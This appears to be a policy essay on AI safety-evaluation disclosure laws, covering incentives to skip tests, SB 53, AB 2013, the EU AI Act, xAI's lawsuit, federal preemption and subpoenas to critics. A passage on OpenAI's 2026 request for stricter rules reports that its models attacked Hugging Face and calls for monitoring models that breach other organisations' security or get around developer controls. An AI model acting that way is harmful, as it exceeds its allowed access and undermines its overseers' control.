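0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 − 1 = −2

A developer may run a safety evaluation if disclosure is voluntary but skip it if disclosure is mandatory, in which case the mandate leaves the public with no result.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the full version of this argument. In their model, a company can pay to learn how much harm its product will do on average. When disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or hasn't tested, so they assume its product is riskier than average, but they don't assume the worst. A company with bad news can therefore hide among those that haven't tested. When disclosure is mandatory, customers correctly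 conclude that a silent company hasn't tested, and they expect average harm.

Let π(h) be the company's profit when customers expect harm h, let E mean the average over all possible results, and let s be the harm that customers expect from a silent company under voluntary disclosure. Before subtracting its cost, a test is worth:

Mandatory disclosure: E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Voluntary disclosure: E[max(π(h) − π(s), 0)]

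Testing is always worth more to a company under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, both because the company can hide a bad result and because customers are suspicious of an untested product. Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more information about the results that exist, while voluntary disclosure gives companies more reason to produce results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple way to determine when each is preferable.

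In the model, a test always has some value before its cost is subtracted, because the company can adjust its price to what it learns. The invented example is harsher, because a bad result costs the company so much that it would lose money even on a free test. That fits a company that fears lawsuits and regulators as well as lost sales.

Injury law can discourage testing too. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American courts in effect penalised manufacturers for studying the long-term dangers of chemicals. To win a case, a victim needed research linking the chemical to her illness, and the manufacturer was usually best placed to do it. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability, while one that found a danger gave plaintiffs evidence against it. Even an excellent testing programme gave no reliable immunity. Wagner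 reported that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research, which she blamed on weak markets and regulation as well as the courts.

Her argument is strongest for harms that take years to appear and have many possible causes. It applies more to a model that gives one crucial piece of advice to someone building a weapon than to an AI agent that breaks into a company's network, because the break-in is noticed sooner and may be traceable through computer logs.

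AI developers also have reasons to test their products that chemical makers may lack. They need evaluations to build their models, and a high hacking score can attract customers looking for capability. They can often add safeguards before release and report the improved result. The leading developers have also published results for years, so customers and critics would notice if one stopped. OpenAI publicly rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which suggests it wasn't avoiding bad news. But outsiders can't tell how many tests a developer chose not to run.

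### What a duty to test changes

Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would not have this drawback if the government could perfectly control how much companies test. In the example, suppose the law requires the test and a company that skips it faces an expected penalty of P. The company loses 2 if it tests and P if it doesn't, so it tests if P is more than 2.

The company may still choose a weak test. Suppose a cheaply designed one also costs 1 but catches only a quarter of the dangerous models, so the chance of a bad result falls from 20% to 5%. The expected gain is:

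0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 25 − 1 = 2.5

The company complies with the law and makes money, but it reassures the public about 15 dangerous models out of every 100 it tests. A duty to test therefore needs to include a standard for the test.

The AI laws go different distances towards this:

- **California** doesn't require any particular test, but a large developer must run the ones its own framework promises.
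- **New York** takes the same approach, though its new office could add to it by making rules.
- **Illinois** will add an auditor from 2028, who won't have to judge whether the promised tests were any good.
- **The European Union** has the only direct duty. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which the evaluators try to make the model misbehave. It doesn't name the tests.

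Courts could also impose a duty to investigate. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), Wagner proposed that liability rules should make corporations investigate the widespread harms they may be causing, not only disclose what they already know. Under such a rule, an AI developer could no longer use its failure to investigate as a defense.

### Promising less

Because SB 53 makes a developer's own safety framework enforceable, we would expect frameworks to become vaguer. Some have, but it is harder to tell how much of the change the law caused.

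Anthropic made the most prominent change. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the company wanted to avoid slowing its development. The new version also added disclosure commitments, in the form of regular risk reports and published safety roadmaps.

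SB 53 is probably not the main reason Anthropic removed the pause pledge, though the removal came less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. If SB 53 enforces that document, the pledge carried little risk of a penalty under the Act, and Anthropic had no strong legal reason to remove it. Competition explains the change better, especially since the new condition refers to competitors. Fear of lawsuits under other laws may also have played some part.

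The separate compliance documents are better evidence of the law's effect. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have one policy for regulators and another for their wider safety commitments. Companies have an innocent reason to do this, because California and the EU require frameworks to cover subjects that an existing policy may leave out. But it can also leave a company's firmest promises, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, in a document that the attorney general can't easily enforce.

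Developers also weakened their promises before SB 53 passed. For example, xAI removed the capability thresholds in its draft framework in August 2025. A good test of the law's effect would be to score the 2026 frameworks on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025, with separate scores for each company's legal and voluntary documents.

Legislators could treat every published safety policy as part of the statutory framework. That would stop companies from moving their commitments between documents, but it would also discourage them from publishing anything they don't have to. Setting a few minimum commitments by law seems better, because a company couldn't escape those by publishing less.

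### Reports that are rushed, vague or too long

SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day a developer releases a model, when it is already hurrying to launch. Its safety staff may have to rush the report because the launch depends on it. The deadline also focuses attention on the public release, even though employees may have been using the model for months.

A law could instead require a short report at release and a full one within 30 days, or a full report every quarter. Researchers would have more time to write carefully, and a quarterly report could cover models that never go on sale. But critics would get the details only after launch, when it is harder to influence what customers think of the model.

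California's training-data law, AB 2013, shows how vague a required disclosure can be. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, but it doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. If the attorney general accepts them, other companies can safely publish as little. The "summaries" required by SB 53 could be just as general.

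A system card of several hundred pages may contain everything a critic needs, but a journalist on deadline won't find it, and the developer can later say that it disclosed the danger. Long reports do less harm in AI safety disclosure than in consumer markets because the main readers are specialists. A one-page table of tests, scores and thresholds at the front would help other readers.

### Fighting disclosure in court

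xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation, in breach of the Fifth. It also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

On 5 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend California's AI data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account too general, because the company hadn't shown how its data differed from its competitors'. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). When the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November,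 the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

The speech claim matters most for SB 53, because a ruling on it could affect every law that requires AI companies to publish something. Courts apply different levels of scrutiny to such laws:

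| Level | What the state must show | Who wants it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | California |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a law that directly serves it | The trial judge applied it |
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law written as narrowly as possible | xAI |

Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information if the requirement meets a lenient test. Sokhansanj explains that xAI wants this rule to apply only to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or only to speech that proposes a sale. Either limit would threaten SB 53 and the RAISE Act, along with many disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

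Developers who oppose disclosure duties have an important precedent in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The case concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to give their views on controversial categories of speech. California agreed in 2025 to stop enforcing them.

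A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by requiring developers to say whether their models pose a catastrophic risk, which is a disputed judgment. The state would answer that the Act covers a company's own product and tests, and doesn't make it take a position on other people's speech. The state has the better argument for test results and the steps a developer took under its framework, but its case is weaker for broad assessments of risk. A law that required more numbers and fewer opinions would therefore be easier to defend and more useful to challengers.

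Trade-secret claims threaten SB 53 less than AB 2013. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no such exception and covers models released since January 2022, before the law passed. Such claims can succeed when a law requires enough detail. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have led to publication of the ingredients in each brand of cigarette. A legislature that required developers to publish their full test questions could face a similar objection, so it would need to require less detail or have developers send the questions to a regulator instead.

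Even a losing lawsuit can delay a law and use up the state's legal budget. But xAI's lawsuit has produced a ruling that vague claims of secrecy aren't enough, which the attorney general can cite when the next developer objects.

### Asking Congress to override state laws

Congress could remove the state disclosure duties by passing a federal law that overrides them, which is called preemption. So far the main attempts at preemption have come from the Trump administration and lack the force of a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). They include a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.

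The technology industry argues for one national rulebook because conflicting state laws are expensive to follow. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said these laws could impose particularly heavy costs on smaller businesses. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument is also weaker for disclosure of safety evaluations than for AI law in general, because the three state laws are nearly identical and most of their duties fall only on the largest developers.

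In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "far too blunt an instrument" (Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). That September the company endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices.

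According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. In exchange, it would override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. Only the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to stop a model, and only if the danger was imminent and roughly met SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

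Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes critics' reactions to the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it would protect people less than existing law does, partly because it seemed to stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. He also objected that the government wouldn't license the auditors, who might then compete to offer developers the easiest audit.

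Anthropic said in June 2026 that states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong federal law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. In a reply included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill as consistent with that position. He said the bill preserved state whistleblower laws and state common law on liability, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on preemption.

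The draft would have mixed effects on outside challengers. A federal duty to test, with outside evaluators, would improve on SB 53, and injured people could still sue for negligence. But a watchdog group could no longer ask a state attorney general to act under SB 53 when a developer breaks its own framework, and would depend on a federal department instead. If Calvin reads the draft correctly, states might also lose the power to get the strongest kind of court order. Challengers seem likely to lose more than they gain, because several states have shown they will sue AI developers.

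The politics have since moved against preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the midterm elections. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. SB 53 would then probably survive wherever it protects people better than the federal law, though courts would have to decide where that is. President Trump could also veto the bill.

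### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its governance and its restructuring as a for-profit company. Encode was lobbying for SB 53 at the time. According to Mint, Encode's Nathan Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, and denied that Musk funded Encode.

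Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI's demand in practice covered every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would gladly have answered if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had a commercial interest in opposing OpenAI. That was a legitimate question, since Musk owned a rival AI company and Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. But a list of donors and a few communications with Musk's companies would have answered it. According to Johnston, the request went much further and could have exposed confidential sources. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that it "doesn't seem great".

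The subpoenas didn't stop either group. SB 53 passed, and in 2026 the Midas Project made the first allegations under it. The effect on other people is harder to see, because there would be no record of an employee deciding not to talk to a watchdog group. A small group may also have to spend much of its budget on a lawyer, whatever the company intended.

OpenAI didn't issue its subpoenas in response to a disclosed evaluation, so they show only that a developer can use this tactic. X Corp. has gone further by suing two nonprofits that collected posts from its platform to study hate speech. Ninth Circuit judges doubted its case at a hearing, and one questioned whether the groups could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. A ruling against X Corp. would reassure groups that publish accurate criticism of AI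 developers.

### Asking for stricter rules

OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. It had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protections against models that get around a developer's own security controls.

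OpenAI's proposal can easily be read as serving the public interest, because the attack had exposed a real gap in the law and the proposed rule fits that gap closely. OpenAI would have to obey the rule too, and it said that its own new safeguards had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

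One interpretation is that OpenAI had already paid for these safeguards and wanted its competitors to pay for them too. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, but added that the protections might also be necessary. His company specialises in AI control systems, so he may know the costs well and could gain from the rules. OpenAI had made a similar point in its 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

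SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the argument that regulation would protect large developers from start-ups, because start-ups would be exempt if the new duties applied only to large developers. The duties would have more effect on competition among large developers, since one that had skimped on monitoring would have to catch up. OpenAI had a third reason to make the request, because several attorneys general were already questioning it and a public call for regulation could make it look responsible.

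Whatever OpenAI's motives, monitoring would make models safer and create records that an investigator could demand. But the public wouldn't see the findings unless developers also had to publish them. A developer can therefore support a stricter safety rule without accepting any more outside scrutiny.

### How lawmakers could limit the bad responses

Each available remedy makes one of these responses less attractive, and most of them take something away from outsiders.

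| Remedy | Response it addresses | What outsiders could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests | Skipping tests or choosing weak ones | Information on dangers that the required tests miss |
| A standard format | Vague or unmanageable reports | Details that the form doesn't ask for |
| Protection for good-faith reports | Avoiding or hiding bad results | Evidence of what the developer knew |
| Confidential filing with an audit | Trade-secret claims and dangerous details | The chance to check the results themselves |
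| Rules against retaliation | Subpoenas, account bans and dismissals | Very little |

Required tests would do the most to stop developers from choosing to stay ignorant, but companies may test only what the law names. Polinsky and Shavell note that in the United States, bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. AI tests also go out of date within months as models improve. A regulator would therefore have to revise the required tests often and keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass.

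A standard reporting form is cheaper and could be introduced immediately. The STREAM standard already lists most of what the form would need for biological and chemical tests. The form should set minimum requirements and leave room for anything else the developer or its evaluators want to report.

Protection for good-faith reports directly reduces the developer's loss from a bad result. In the example, if that loss is B instead of 25, the rigorous test is worth 3 − 0.2B, so it is worth running whenever B is below 15. SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't help a developer whose report is accurate and alarming, because it protects only developers whose reports turn out to be wrong.

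Aviation offers a model for this kind of protection. American pilots who accidentally violate a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator if they report the violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. The public can read the reports with names removed.

But protection alone wouldn't make a developer choose the better test. The weak test in the example is worth 3.75 − 0.05B, which is more than the rigorous one at any value of B, because it produces more good results to advertise. A legislature would have to combine protection with a required test. It should also keep the protection narrow, for example by reducing penalties for a danger that the developer reported promptly and fixed. It shouldn't stop injured people from using the report in court, since the report may be their only proof that the developer knew of the danger.

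Confidential filing lets a developer report details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. Outsiders then depend on the regulator to notice problems, but American vehicle regulators missed the General Motors ignition defect for years despite having data about it. An independent audit reduces that danger if the public can read the auditor's conclusions, including which tests were run and which the developer failed. A regulator should choose the auditor, because an auditor chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient to keep the client. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent developers from seeking out lenient evaluators.

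Rules against retaliation reduce scrutiny the least and should cover more people than SB 53 protects now. Contractors who run safety tests, and researchers who test a model in good faith, face many of the same risks as employees. Nonprofits need protection from subpoenas like OpenAI's. California lets people ask for early dismissal and their legal fees if a company sues them over statements on a public issue, but that law is aimed at lawsuits, not subpoenas. A legislature could require a company to show a judge why it needs a critic's records before demanding them, and to pay the critic's costs if the request is too broad. A company with a real reason to suspect that a rival was paying its critics could still find out.
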